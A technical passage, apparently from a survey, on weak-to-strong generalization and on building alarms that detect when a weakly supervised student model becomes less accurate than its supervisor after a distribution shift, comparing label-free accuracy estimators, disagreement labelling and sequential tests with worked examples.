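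Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the result to a family of error measures that includes *cross-entropy*, the usual −ln *p* loss for classifiers, where *p* is the probability given to the correct answer. The misfit becomes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

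**KL(student, supervisor) = Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ*/*wᵢ*)**

where *sᵢ* and *wᵢ* are the probabilities that the two models give to answer *i*. The student has to minimize this quantity, whereas ordinary training puts the supervisor's probabilities first.

They tested this with GPT-2 models on four text datasets and with AlexNet supervising DINO models on photographs. Test losses tended to be lower when misfits were larger, but the misfit was consistently larger than the gain, so using it to estimate the gain would have been too optimistic. They attribute much of the difference to the students' inability to represent the truth exactly.

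A lower cross-entropy doesn't guarantee higher accuracy, as Mulgund and Pabbaraju point out. Suppose a supervisor gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 on eight yes-or-no questions and 0.01 on two others. A student gives the correct answer 0.8 on seven of the same ten questions and 0.4 on the other three. The student's average loss is 0.43 and the supervisor's is 1.33, because the supervisor was very confident in its two mistakes. But the student is right on 70% of the questions and the supervisor on 80%, so an alarm based on accuracy should go off even though the student has the lower loss.

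Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, no longer require a convex set or a student that can represent the truth. They average over training runs and show that the gain is at least the misfit minus a remainder. For squared error, the remainder is

**2 × √(student's error) × √(student's average squared distance from its "posterior mean" supervisor)**

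The posterior mean supervisor is the average of all the supervisors that could have produced this student. Xu and colleagues prove that the remainder vanishes for very large students in one regression model, where training and test inputs come from the same source. In general, calculating the remainder requires the student's true error, which someone without labels doesn't know.

An exact formula for classifiers makes the difficulty plain. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, show that when each example has one correct answer,

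**supervisor's loss − student's loss = average of ln(student's probability for the correct answer ÷ supervisor's probability for it)**

Anyone can calculate this ratio for every possible answer without labels. But only the correct label shows which answer's ratio to use.

### How a shift breaks the guarantee

The equation with *s*, *w* and *g* is true for any data, but the argument that its last term can't be negative relies on the student having the smallest possible misfit, which training ensures only on the distribution the student learned from. On other data, the last term can be negative and larger in magnitude than the misfit.

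For example, suppose a supervisor estimates temperatures two degrees too high in the morning and exactly right in the afternoon. The student can learn the correct temperature plus any constant, but can't tell morning from afternoon. If half its training data come from each, it learns to be one degree too high all day. The new data come only from afternoons:

| | Old data, half mornings | New data, afternoons only |
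|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's error | (2² + 0²)/2 = 2 | 0 |
| Student's error | 1 | 1 |
| Misfit | 1 | 1 |
| Last term of the equation | 0 | −2 |
| Student's gain | +1 | −1 |

All three conditions hold on the old data. The misfit is the same on the new data, but the gain has become a loss of equal size.

The example involves a deployment shift. A labelling shift doesn't break the theorem in the same way, because the student trains and is tested on the same new source, and the theorem allows any supervisor, however bad. Yet Jeon and colleagues found students below their supervisors after a labelling shift, so other conditions of the theorem must have failed. Even with correct labels, their student got most of the photographs with glass blur wrong, so it probably couldn't represent the true labelling. It also learned from a limited number of photographs, and the researchers measured accuracy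 instead of loss.

### How closely students copy their supervisors

Burns and colleagues measured how often students agreed with their supervisors on test data. After ordinary training, agreement was consistently high, and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. When agreement is higher than accuracy, the student must have repeated some of the supervisor's mistakes. If a supervisor is right on 70% of examples and the student agrees with it on 85%, they share a wrong answer on at least 15% of examples, which is half of the supervisor's mistakes.

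Larger students repeated fewer of these mistakes, although they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues reduced the copying further by adding a *confidence loss* to the training objective. This term rewards a student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the labels. It lowered agreement with the supervisor mainly on examples the supervisor got wrong. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

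On familiar data, then, lower agreement often accompanied a better student. But this depends on where the student disagrees. For a yes-or-no task,

**lead = share supervisor gets wrong × disagreement rate there − share supervisor gets right × disagreement rate there**

Here is an invented case in which the overall disagreement is the same before and after a shift:

| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
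| Supervisor's accuracy | 80% | 60% |
| Disagreement where the supervisor is wrong | 40% | 12% |
| Disagreement where the supervisor is right | 5% | 12% |
| Overall disagreement | 12% | 12% |
| Share of disagreements the student wins | 67% | 40% |
| Lead | +4.0 | −2.4 |

On the old data, the student disagrees with its supervisor mostly when the supervisor is wrong, but on the new data it is equally likely to disagree whether the supervisor is right or wrong. Since the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student replaces a correct answer with a wrong one in 60% of those disagreements.

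Falling disagreement also doesn't show that the student is still ahead of its supervisor. In Burns and colleagues' reward-modelling experiments, students much larger than their supervisors often improved at first and then got worse, well before finishing one pass through the training data. On language tasks, stopping when performance measured against correct labels peaked gave a PGR 15 percentage points higher than training to the end. Using the weak labels to decide when to stop gave only about a third of that improvement.

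Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, found a similar pattern in simple image-like data. With plenty of examples, the student reached almost zero error while still disagreeing with many of the supervisor's labels. After further training, it fitted all the labels, and its error rose to about the supervisor's level.

A student can even end up less accurate than its supervisor. In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-XL to pick the less harmful of two replies, using labels from the much smaller GPT-2-Base. When they trained the student for longer to make it imitate its supervisor more closely, its accuracy fell below the supervisor's 90.95%. They also prove that the two models' losses differ by at most a constant times the square root of the models' KL divergence. Like the limit on accuracy,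 this bound is the same whether the student does better or worse than its supervisor.

### Labelling only the disagreements

A few correct labels can settle the sign of the lead, provided that they go to the right examples. Labels for examples on which the models agree are wasted, because these examples don't affect the lead. The procedure is short:

1. Run both models on the new data and collect every example on which they disagree.
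2. Draw a random sample of these and label them, without showing the labeller which model gave which answer.
3. Count how often each model is right, leaving out cases where both are wrong.
4. Apply a *sign test*, which gives the probability that a fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven.

If the supervisor wins 60 of 100 disagreements, the two-sided p-value is about 0.06. This is fairly good evidence that the student has fallen below the supervisor, though it just misses the usual threshold of 0.05. With *D* = 12%, the student's estimated lead is −2.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −4.7 to +0.1, so a substantial lead for the student is very unlikely.

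To see how much labelling this saves, suppose that *q* really is 0.4. The standard error of its estimate from *n* disagreements is √(0.4 × 0.6/*n*). For the difference from 0.5 to be two standard errors,

***n* = 4 × 0.24 ÷ 0.1² = 96**

A random sample of all the new data contains only 12 disagreements per 100 examples, so it would take about 800 labels to find 96 of them. The saving is always a factor of 1/*D*, so it is greatest when the models rarely disagree.

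Ninety-six labels is a minimum, though, because a test of that size would miss the reversal by chance about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 190 labelled disagreements, or 1,600 labels on randomly chosen examples.

Detecting a very small deficit still takes many labels. If the models disagree on 20% of yes-or-no questions, a half-point deficit takes about 6,400 labelled disagreements, compared with 32,000 random labels. Tasks with many possible answers also need more labels, because both models can be wrong in different ways. On glass blur, the supervisor was right on 9.56% of photographs and the student on 7.82%, so exactly one of them was right on at most 17.38%. If they disagreed on 40% of the photographs, more than half of the labels would go to photographs that both models got wrong.

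### When nobody can label them reliably

The examples on which the student and supervisor disagree may be the hardest in the data. Jeon and colleagues mention cosmology, healthcare and biology as fields where even experts can struggle to label data accurately. Burns and colleagues imagine a future model that writes a million lines of code too complicated for people to judge.

Labels with random errors are still useful. Suppose a labeller picks the right model in 80% of disagreements, whichever model that is. A true *q* of 0.4 will then look like 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. This is still below 0.5, so the sign is correct, but establishing it takes about 270 labels instead of 96.

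Labelling errors that favor one model are much more dangerous. Suppose the student wins 60% of the disagreements, but the labeller shares some of the supervisor's misconceptions and wrongly sides with it in 30% of those wins. The student then appears to win only 0.6 × 0.7 = 42%. A true lead of 2.4 points looks like a deficit of about 1.9, and collecting more labels only makes the wrong conclusion look more certain. A human supervisor therefore shouldn't label the disagreements. Another model may be no better, since models often share mistakes.

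To check for bias, one can give the labeller some disagreements from the old data, where the correct answers are available, and see whether the labeller's mistakes favor the student or the supervisor. This won't reveal a bias that appears only with the new data. Making the judgment easier may also help. Burns and colleagues describe methods in which people ask models to criticize an answer or split a problem into simpler parts. Sometimes one can wait for the correct answer, such as a biopsy result after a scan.

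If we keep the student but use the supervisor's answer wherever the two disagree, we get the supervisor's answer on every example, which is the same as using the supervisor alone.

If people can label only some of the disagreements, calculating a range is better than ignoring the rest. Suppose that, out of 100 disagreements on a yes-or-no task, the supervisor wins 45, the student wins 25, and nobody can decide the other 30. The student's share of wins is then between 25% and 55%, and with *D* = 12%, its lead over the supervisor is between −6.0 and +1.2 points, before allowing for sampling error. Dropping the undecided cases would put the lead at −3.4 points and hide the possibility that the student is ahead. If the supervisor had won 55 of the 70 decided cases, the estimated lead would be negative however the other 30 turned out.

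## Confidence and other label-free estimates

Most classifiers give a probability for each possible answer, and the highest of these is the model's *confidence*. Models are often less confident on unfamiliar data, so a drop in confidence can indicate lost accuracy. Measuring confidence requires no reference models or new labels, so it is the obvious alternative to ALine-D. But it is a risky way to compare a student with its supervisor, because the student's confidence reflects how well it has learned the supervisor's answers, including the wrong ones.

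### Three estimates from confidence

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, compare several estimators. Three of them use confidence directly:

- *Average confidence* (AC) is the model's mean confidence on the new data.
- *Difference of confidences* (DoC) is its accuracy on old data plus the change in its mean confidence from old to new data.
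- *Average thresholded confidence* (ATC), which Garg and colleagues introduced, is the share of new examples on which confidence is above a threshold. The threshold is the level that makes the same share on old data equal to the model's accuracy there.

Suppose a model is right on seven of ten old examples. These are its confidences, in percent:

| Data | Confidence on each example | Mean |
|---|---|---|
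| Old | 99, 97, 95, 92, 88, 81, 74, 66, 58, 52 | 80.2 |
| New | 98, 93, 85, 77, 72, 68, 64, 60, 55, 51 | 72.3 |

For ATC, seven old examples have to be above the threshold, so the threshold can be 70%. Five new examples are above 70%, so ATC estimates an accuracy of 50%. AC estimates 72.3%, and DoC estimates 70 + 72.3 − 80.2 = 62.1%.

The seven old examples above the threshold need not be the seven that the model got right. In general,

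**accuracy = share above the threshold − share above it but wrong + share below it but right**

ATC sets its confidence threshold so that, on old data, the share of confident mistakes equals the share of hesitant correct answers. Its accuracy estimate is right on new data only if the two shares stay equal. If confident mistakes become more common and hesitant correct answers don't, the estimate is too high.

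### How large the errors are

Baek and colleagues compared these methods with ALine-D. The table shows mean absolute errors in percentage points:

| New data | ATC | DoC | AC | ALine-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.21 | 3.87 | 4.51 | 1.11 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 4.35 | 7.64 | 8.23 | 3.93 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 1.14 | 11.50 | 66.2 | 2.06 |
| CIFAR-10 with snow | 1.31 | 5.49 | 5.94 | 1.32 |
| FMoW | 1.53 | 2.60 | 2.89 | 1.30 |
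| RxRx1 | 2.97 | 0.75 | 2.46 | 0.27 |
| Camelyon17 | 11.93 | 13.57 | 13.30 | 5.47 |
| iWildCam | 12.12 | 5.02 | 4.46 | 4.95 |

ATC was clearly better than ALine-D on ImageNet-V2 and level with it on snow, while AC was slightly better on iWildCam. AC's error of 66.2 points on ImageNet-V2 looks like a mistake. On natural shifts from ImageNet, Garg and colleagues measured an AC error of 18.13 points. It fell to 6.02 after *temperature scaling*, which brings a model's confidence on old data closer to its accuracy there without changing its answers.

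All the methods did much worse when the new data contained unfamiliar subtypes of a familiar class. In Garg and colleagues' tests of this type, ATC's error was 6.6 to 18.3 points after temperature scaling, and the errors of AC and DoC were above 21. These errors are far larger than most of the leads Jeon and colleagues measured.

An alarm can still work with large errors in estimated accuracy if they are the same for both models, but they probably won't be. Baek and colleagues found that ATC was generally inaccurate for models with low accuracy on new data, while ALine-D worked equally well for good and bad models. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) reports that confidence-based methods usually overestimate accuracy, and by more when accuracy is lower. This makes differences between models look smaller than they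 are. If a method adds 15 points to a student with 50% accuracy and 10 points to a supervisor with 60%, a ten-point deficit looks like five, and another five points of error could hide it completely.

### When the student has learned its supervisor's confidence

Garg et al. and Baek et al. tested models trained on correct labels. A weakly supervised student is at best calibrated to its supervisor's answers rather than to the truth. A student trained on the supervisor's probabilities instead of its final answers can copy the supervisor's confidence directly.

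The problem is worst after a labelling shift. Suppose a supervisor is right on 50% of blurred photographs, with a mean confidence of 65% because the blur is unfamiliar. Its student has trained on thousands of blurred photographs with the supervisor's labels. On new ones, the student agrees with the supervisor 85% of the time and has a mean confidence of 85%, but it is right on only 46%. AC therefore overestimates the student's accuracy relative to the supervisor's, giving it a 20-point lead when it is four points behind.

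ATC and DoC probably wouldn't fix this. They adjust for the student's accuracy on old photographs, but the student never trained on old photographs and may be less confident on them than on blurred ones. Its estimated accuracy would then rise after the shift, while the supervisor's would fall. In terms of the equation above, the student has learned many of its supervisor's mistakes well enough to score above the threshold when it is wrong.

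Deployment shift is less of a problem, because the new data are unfamiliar to both models and the old labels can be used to correct for confidence that the student learned on old data. If both models are confidently wrong about the same new examples, the overestimates of their accuracy partly cancel in the student's estimated lead. The student could still be overconfident in ways that its supervisor isn't, for example after training with Burns and colleagues' confidence loss. A human supervisor gives no probabilities, so these methods can't estimate the human's accuracy to compare with the student's.

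### Ranking models in ODP-Bench

*ODP-Bench* is the broadest recent comparison, with 1,444 trained models, 29 test sets and ten methods. It measures how well each method ranks models by accuracy, which is more relevant to an alarm than the method's average error. Unlike some earlier studies, it ranks models of different designs together.

*ODP-Bench* counts a method as effective on a test set if its rank correlation with accuracy is above 0.7. The table shows how often six of the methods reached that level, along with their correlations on the three natural shifts that Jeon and colleagues used:

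| Method | Test sets above 0.7 | FMoW | iWildCam | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 20 of 29 | 0.859 | 0.508 | −0.637 |
| ATC | 19 of 29 | 0.964 | 0.669 | 0.296 |
| COTT | 18 of 29 | 0.955 | 0.618 | 0.668 |
| Neighborhood invariance | 15 of 27 | 0.299 | 0.540 | −0.513 |
| Nuclear norm | 7 of 29 | 0.716 | 0.103 | 0.632 |
| DoC | 5 of 29 | 0.172 | 0.341 | −0.506 |

COTT compares the model's predictions on new data with the distribution of correct answers in the old data. Neighborhood invariance measures how often the model's answer stays the same when the input is changed slightly.

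A correlation of 0.7 is a low standard for an alarm. If the scatter is roughly normal, a method with that correlation puts about three in four random pairs of models in the right order, and it would do worse on pairs with similar accuracy. ATC's correlation of 0.964 on FMoW corresponds to about 92% of pairs. On Camelyon17, agreement would order only 27% of pairs correctly, so an alarm based on it would be wrong more often than right.

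Agreement can rank models well even where calibration is poor, as it did on RxRx1. A confidence method can also do this. ATC's correlation on RxRx1 was 0.983, although DoC's was −0.738.

Most methods ranked models well on images with artificial damage such as blur and noise, but badly on groups that break a spurious correlation. One test set consists of blond men from a face dataset in which most blond people are women. No method was effective on it, possibly because models confidently classify these men as not blond. When *ODP-Bench* tested groups without a strong spurious correlation, the methods it tried mostly worked. A student that has learned a shortcut from its supervisor's labels could be confidently wrong in the same way as the models tested on blond men.

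How well these methods work can also depend on pretraining. In tests on one dataset of objects in different styles, ATC and COTT ranked models better after pretraining without class labels, while agreement worked best after pretraining with them. AlexNet learned from labels and DINO without them, so a method may well be more reliable for one than the other.

### Adding the spread of the answers

A model that calls every photograph a dog can be very confident. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, therefore combine confidence with *dispersity*, which is how evenly a model's predictions are spread over the classes. Their most successful measure is the *nuclear norm*. Put the model's probabilities in a table *P*, with a row for each of *n* examples and a column for each of *k* classes. Then

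**score = sum of the singular values of *P* ÷ √(*n* × min(*n*, *k*))**

The singular values measure how far the rows extend in independent directions. Here are the scores for four examples and two classes:

| Predictions | Mean confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Certain, two examples in each class | 100% | 1.00 |
| Certain, all four in the same class | 100% | 0.71 |
| 70% sure, two examples in each class | 70% | 0.70 |
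| 50% for each class on every example | 50% | 0.50 |

The score detects the collapse into one class that mean confidence misses. But on four examples, two from each of two classes, a hesitant model that gets all four right can score slightly below a confident model that gets only two right. A student that is more confident than its supervisor could therefore score higher without being more accurate. The score also doesn't estimate accuracy, so it can't show how much more accurate one model is than the other.

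Deng and colleagues tested 12 measures on two tasks. In tracking one model across many test sets, the nuclear norm had an average *R*² of 0.984, compared with 0.891 for ATC. In ranking many models on one test set, it had an average rank correlation of 0.883, compared with 0.760 for ATC. An alarm involves the second task, which seems to be harder. The nuclear norm's lead over ATC was especially large on Camelyon17, at 0.772 to 0.111, but it became less reliable when the rarest class was less than 40% as common as the most common one.

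These results depend heavily on which models are tested. On ImageNet-V2, the nuclear norm's rank correlation was 0.939 in Deng and colleagues' tests but 0.260 in *ODP-Bench*, which used a different collection of models. A good published score is therefore weak evidence that the measure will rank a new student and supervisor correctly.

### Two worlds with the same inputs

No label-free method can work on every shift. Li and Cai's coin-flip example shows this for squared error, and Garg and colleagues prove a general version for accuracy. Unless the user restricts which models are possible, accuracy on new data can be identified only if the old data, the new inputs and the assumptions about the shift together determine the probability that each answer is correct for every new input. These probabilities would also be enough to build the best possible classifier.

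Here is an invented case, adapted from one of their examples. Tissue slides are dark, medium or light. Both models call dark slides tumours and light ones healthy, but the supervisor calls medium slides tumours and the student calls them healthy. The old data contain 1,000 slides:

| Shade | Tumour | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Dark | 320 | 80 |
| Medium | 120 | 180 |
| Light | 60 | 240 |

The student is right on 74% of these slides and the supervisor on 68%. A new hospital then sends 1,000 slides, of which 544 are dark, 264 medium and 192 light. This is consistent with two different worlds:

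- Each shade still means what it did before, so 40% of the medium slides are tumours. This is a *covariate shift*.
- Tumours now make up 80% of slides instead of 50%, but tumours and healthy tissue look the same as before. This is a *label shift*, and 192 of the 264 medium slides are tumours.

| | Covariate shift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|
| Student's accuracy | 74.7% | 68.0% |
| Supervisor's accuracy | 69.4% | 80.0% |
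| Lead | +5.3 | −12.0 |

The old data and the new inputs are the same in the two worlds. Both models also give the same answers in each, with the same confidence, internal representations and agreement with any reference model. Any method that uses only these must make the same prediction in both worlds, so it will rank the two models wrongly in one of them. Choosing a label-free method therefore means making an assumption about the shift. If the user knew which kind of shift had occurred, reweighting the old slides would give the right answer.

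### An error bound and its assumption

Rosenfeld and Garg state their assumption openly and get an upper bound on a model's error in return. A model's error is its disagreement with the correct answers, so

**new error = old error + (disagreement with the truth on new data − disagreement with the truth on old data)**

Nobody can calculate the part in brackets without new labels. Rosenfeld and Garg replace the truth with a *critic*, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal features or its raw scores for each class. They train the critic to agree with the model on old data and disagree with it on new data. The increase in disagreement from old to new data is the *disagreement discrepancy*. The method assumes that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as the truth's. If so, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

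**new error ≤ old error + critic's discrepancy + √[(*m* + 4*n*) ln(1/δ) ÷ (2*mn*)]**

where *m* and *n* are the numbers of old and new examples. Suppose the model's old error is 10%, and the critic disagrees with it on 4% of old examples and 22% of new ones. With 10,000 examples of each kind and δ = 0.01, the last term is 3.4 points. The new error is then at most 10 + 18 + 3.4 = 31.4%.

For ordinary training methods, a critic that used the raw scores gave a valid upper bound on the error in 98.9% of Rosenfeld and Garg's tests, while ATC's estimate was at least as high as the true error in only 30%. The bounds were 15 points from the true error on average, compared with 6.7 for ATC's estimates. For models trained to represent old and new data similarly, the bounds were valid in only 75% of tests, because this training also makes it harder for a critic to treat the two differently.

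Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, prove that with more than two classes, training the critic on the original objective can miss the most damaging critic even with unlimited data, which makes the bound too optimistic. Their replacement objective penalizes the critic by −ln(1 − *p*) on new data, where *p* is the probability the critic gives to the model's answer. It found a larger discrepancy than the original objective did in almost 80% of 130 combinations of model and shift. With either objective, the bound still failed more often than its guarantee allows when δ was small.

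Even valid upper bounds on two models' errors don't show which model is more accurate. If the student's error is at most 31% and the supervisor's is at most 40%, the true errors could be 30% for the student and 20% for the supervisor. The student's richer features may also give its critic more ways to disagree with it, which would loosen the student's bound without making the student worse. The method is more useful for checking whether the student meets a minimum accuracy than for detecting that it has fallen below its supervisor.

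### Predicting failure from internal representations

Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, also look for signs of weakness before seeing any new data. For the cloud of points that each class forms in a network's next-to-last layer, they measure the effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in which the cloud spreads, and the *utility*, which is low when the network has compressed the cloud more than separating the classes requires. Low values of both suggest that the network relies on a few features specialized to the old data.

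Chou and colleagues tested this on pairs of ImageNet models with the same design but different training. The measures gave a clear prediction for 14 pairs, which the researchers then compared on nine new datasets. The model predicted to do better did so in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%). Choosing the model with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right 37% of the time.

This result is impressive, but it addresses a different problem, because the new datasets had new classes and each network got a new final layer trained on correct labels. On damaged pictures with the original classes, accuracy on old data was the best predictor, and the geometric pattern did not hold. A student and supervisor also usually have different designs, so their measurements may not be comparable. Because the measures use only old data, they rank the models in the same order for every shift, including in the two worlds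 above.

### Inputs, assumptions and failures

All the methods below need the model's probabilities or internal features, except ALine-D, which needs only answers. ATC is worth calculating as a second signal for a reversal alarm after a deployment shift. After a labelling shift, its prediction that the student is ahead is not very reliable.

| Method | Inputs | Assumption | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|
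| AC | Confidence on new data | Mean confidence equals accuracy | Overconfidence, including confidence in a supervisor's mistakes |
| DoC | Old accuracy, confidence on old and new data | Accuracy changes by as much as mean confidence | Reversed rankings on RxRx1 and Camelyon17 |
| ATC | Same as DoC | Confident mistakes and hesitant correct answers stay in balance | Models with low accuracy, unfamiliar kinds of a class, spurious correlations |
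| Nuclear norm | All class probabilities on new data | Better models are more confident and spread their answers more evenly | Strong class imbalance, results that vary with the pool of models |
| Disagreement-discrepancy bound | Old labels, new inputs, features or raw scores | A simple critic's discrepancy is at least as large as the truth's | Features trained to hide the shift, critics that miss the largest discrepancy, no order between models |
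| Representation geometry | Features and labels on old data | Overcompressed classes mean poor transfer | Damaged images with the same classes |
| ALine-D | Old labels, answers from at least three models on old and new data | Accuracy and agreement follow the same line | Scattered accuracy, mistakes shared with reference models |

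## Setting, testing and running the alarm

An alarm for reversals needs three possible results. "Ahead" means the student can stay in use, "behind" means it has probably fallen below its supervisor, and "cannot tell" means someone should gather more evidence. If reversals are rare, most warnings could be false under the simpler rule of reporting "behind" whenever the predicted lead is negative.

### From predicted lead to result

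1. Freeze the student, the supervisor, the reference models and the labelled old data.
2. Collect a window of new examples, of a size chosen in advance, and run all the models on it.
3. Estimate the student's lead with ALine-D's formula.
4. Bootstrap the estimate. Draw examples at random with replacement from the old and new samples, draw reference models in the same way, recalculate the lead, and repeat this 1,000 times. The spread of the results is the standard error. Draw whole models instead of pairs, because each model appears in many pairs.
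5. Check for the warning signs of an unreliable line. If there is a serious one, the result is "cannot tell", whatever the predicted lead.
6. Turn the lead into a probability of reversal and compare it with two thresholds, one for "ahead" and one for "behind".

The bootstrap covers only the error from having limited examples and reference models. It misses the error that arises when the references share the supervisor's new mistakes, or when the student follows a different line from the references. Past shifts with correct labels give a better estimate of the total error, so it is safer to use the larger of the two estimates.

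Freezing a model is difficult when it runs on another company's servers, because the company can update it without notice. For language models that grade other models' answers, Li (2026) proposes in *Who Drifted* that the grader rescore a fixed set of human-labelled examples at regular intervals. Since the examples never change, any change in the gap between the grader's scores and the human labels must come from the grader. When Li replaced one version of Gemini with another, the method detected the change in all 60 runs. A reversal alarm can use the old data for the same purpose.

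### Testing the alarm on past shifts

A backtest runs the alarm on past shifts for which correct labels now exist. It should hold out whole shifts. With 12 past changes of hospital, every adjustable part of the alarm would be set on 11 of them and tested on the twelfth, repeating until each change has been held out once. Splitting the slides at random would put the same hospital's stain in both the tuning and test sets, and the alarm would look better than it is.

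The main measures are:

- *Sensitivity*, the share of reversals that trigger a warning.
- The *false-alarm rate*, the share of shifts without a reversal that trigger one.
- *Warning time*, which is how much earlier the warning comes than the correct labels. If the labels would reveal a reversal after eight weeks and the warning comes after three, the warning time is five weeks.

It's worth counting "cannot tell" separately, since an alarm that always gave this result would have no false alarms.

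Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, ran a very large test of this kind with US census data. They trained a separate model for each state and Puerto Rico to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They trained each model on 2014 data and tested it on the other 50 places over five years, which makes 250 test sets per model. Each place appears five times, so the 250 shifts are not independent. Someone copying the design should hold out all of a place's years together.

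For images, *ODP-Bench* provides public models trained on all but one style or location and tested on the one left out. These models learned from correct labels, so a backtest would still require training weakly supervised students. The prediction methods in the benchmark worked well on artificially damaged images but generally failed on natural shifts, so a backtest on blurred photographs could greatly overestimate how well the alarm would work at a new hospital.

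Most users will have too few past shifts to estimate the alarm's sensitivity and false-alarm rate precisely. If the alarm catches seven of ten reversals, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 35% to 93%. If it gives no false alarms on 20 harmless shifts, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14%. Training more students on the same shifts doesn't help much, because their results depend on the same new data.

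### Why most warnings can be false

If 10% of shifts cause a reversal, 1,000 shifts will include about 100 reversals. An alarm with a sensitivity of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 15% detects about 70 of them and also goes off for about 135 of the other 900 shifts. Only 70 of its 205 warnings, or about 34%, are correct.

The same alarm can be much more or less trustworthy elsewhere:

| Shifts that cause a reversal | Warnings that are right | Reversals among shifts without a warning |
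|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 34% | 3.8% |
| 30% | 67% | 13% |
| 50% | 82% | 26% |

In Jeon and colleagues' experiments, student models fell below their supervisors on about half of the kinds of damaged photographs, but the average student outperformed its supervisor in every text experiment. The base rate of students falling below their supervisors on one kind of data can therefore be badly wrong for another.

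The predicted lead should take the base rate into account too. Let *m* be the student's average true lead on past shifts and τ its standard deviation, and let σ be the typical error of the predictions in the backtest. If leads and errors are roughly normal and the predictions aren't biased, then

**updated lead = *m* + *k* × (predicted lead − *m*), where *k* = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²)**

**chance of reversal = Φ(−updated lead ÷ (σ√*k*))**

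When the predictions are less accurate, *k* is smaller and the updated lead stays closer to the usual one. So if an inaccurate method predicts a small deficit, the student may still be more likely to be ahead than behind.

### Setting the thresholds from costs

Let *p* be the chance of reversal, *M* the cost of missing a reversal, *F* the cost of going back to the supervisor when the student was still ahead, and *K* the cost of labelling enough disagreements to settle the matter. The expected cost is *pM* for keeping the student, (1 − *p*)*F* for going back, and *K* for labelling. If labels are cheap, labelling is the best option unless *p* is very low or very high, so the rule is:

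- "Ahead" if *p* is below *K*/*M*.
- "Behind" if *p* is above 1 − *K*/*F*.
- "Cannot tell" in between.

Suppose a missed reversal wastes 500 hours of staff time, a needless return to the supervisor wastes 250 hours, and labelling takes 25 hours. The thresholds are then 5% and 90%. "Cannot tell" will be a common result, as it should be, because labelling takes much less time than either mistake wastes.

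If nobody can label the new data, the only threshold is *F*/(*F* + *M*), which is 33% here. Going back is the better choice when *p* is above it, so warnings that are right 34% of the time would barely justify going back.

The harm from a missed reversal depends on the size of the deficit, the number of cases and how long the deficit would otherwise last. Over 2,000 cases, a student makes 100 more mistakes than its supervisor if it is five percentage points less accurate, and ten more if it is half a point less accurate.

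### Looking at the data more than once

If a test has a 5% false-alarm rate each time it is run, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 independent runs is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Li tried a common kind of monitor, which repeats a test on a rolling window after every new observation, on data streams in which nothing changed. It gave a false alarm on 75% of them.

One can divide the error allowance among the looks. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, consider giving look *i* a share of 6/(π²*i*²), since these shares never add up to more than 1. With a total allowance of 10%, the tenth look gets only 0.06%, so a reversal that starts late is hard to detect. They show that such corrections lose a lot of sensitivity because the corrections ignore how much successive looks have in common.

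Sequential tests avoid the problem. One kind works like a series of bets against the claim that the student is at least as good as its supervisor. The tester starts with a wealth of 1 and labels randomly chosen disagreements on yes-or-no questions one at a time, multiplying the wealth by 1.2 whenever the supervisor is right and by 0.8 whenever the student is. If the student is right in at least half of the disagreements, the wealth can't grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore check after every label and stop as soon as the wealth reaches 20. If the supervisor is right in 60% of the disagreements, this takes about 150 labels on average.

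### Sequential tests with labels

Podkopaev and Ramdas watch a single model's error. They calculate a lower bound on its new error that is valid at every moment at once, and raise an alarm when

**lower bound on new error > upper bound on old error + tolerance**

The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, however long the test runs. The method assumes that the examples are independent and that the loss has a maximum, but it assumes nothing about the kind of shift. It needs correct labels, though these can arrive late. In one experiment, a network trained on clean handwritten digits was tested on altered ones, with a tolerance of ten percentage points. The only consistently harmful alteration was moving the digits, which is probably the mildest change to a person.

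An alarm for reversals has to test the difference between the student's accuracy and its supervisor's, because the student's error can rise without a reversal. If the student's accuracy drops from 95% to 80% and its supervisor's from 90% to 70%, a test of the student's error alone should go off, even though the student's lead has doubled from 5 to 10 points.

Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, does this for companies that replace one model with another. The student can take the place of the new model and the supervisor that of the old one. The method, called DISCERN, has two stages:

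1. It tracks how often the models disagree. If an upper bound on the disagreement rate is below the loss the user can tolerate, the new model is safe, and nobody has to label anything.
2. Otherwise, people label a sample of the disagreements until the results show either that the loss is below the tolerance or that the new model is worse.

Balachandran proves that the number of labels needed grows roughly with (*D*/ε)², where *D* is the disagreement rate and ε the tolerance. A method that ignores disagreement needs about 1/*D* times as many. In tests on 785 pairs of models, DISCERN needed no labels for 56% of the harmless updates. When it did need labels, the median was 327, compared with 2,906 for labelling examples at random. It detected 98.6% of the harmful updates and raised no false alarms.

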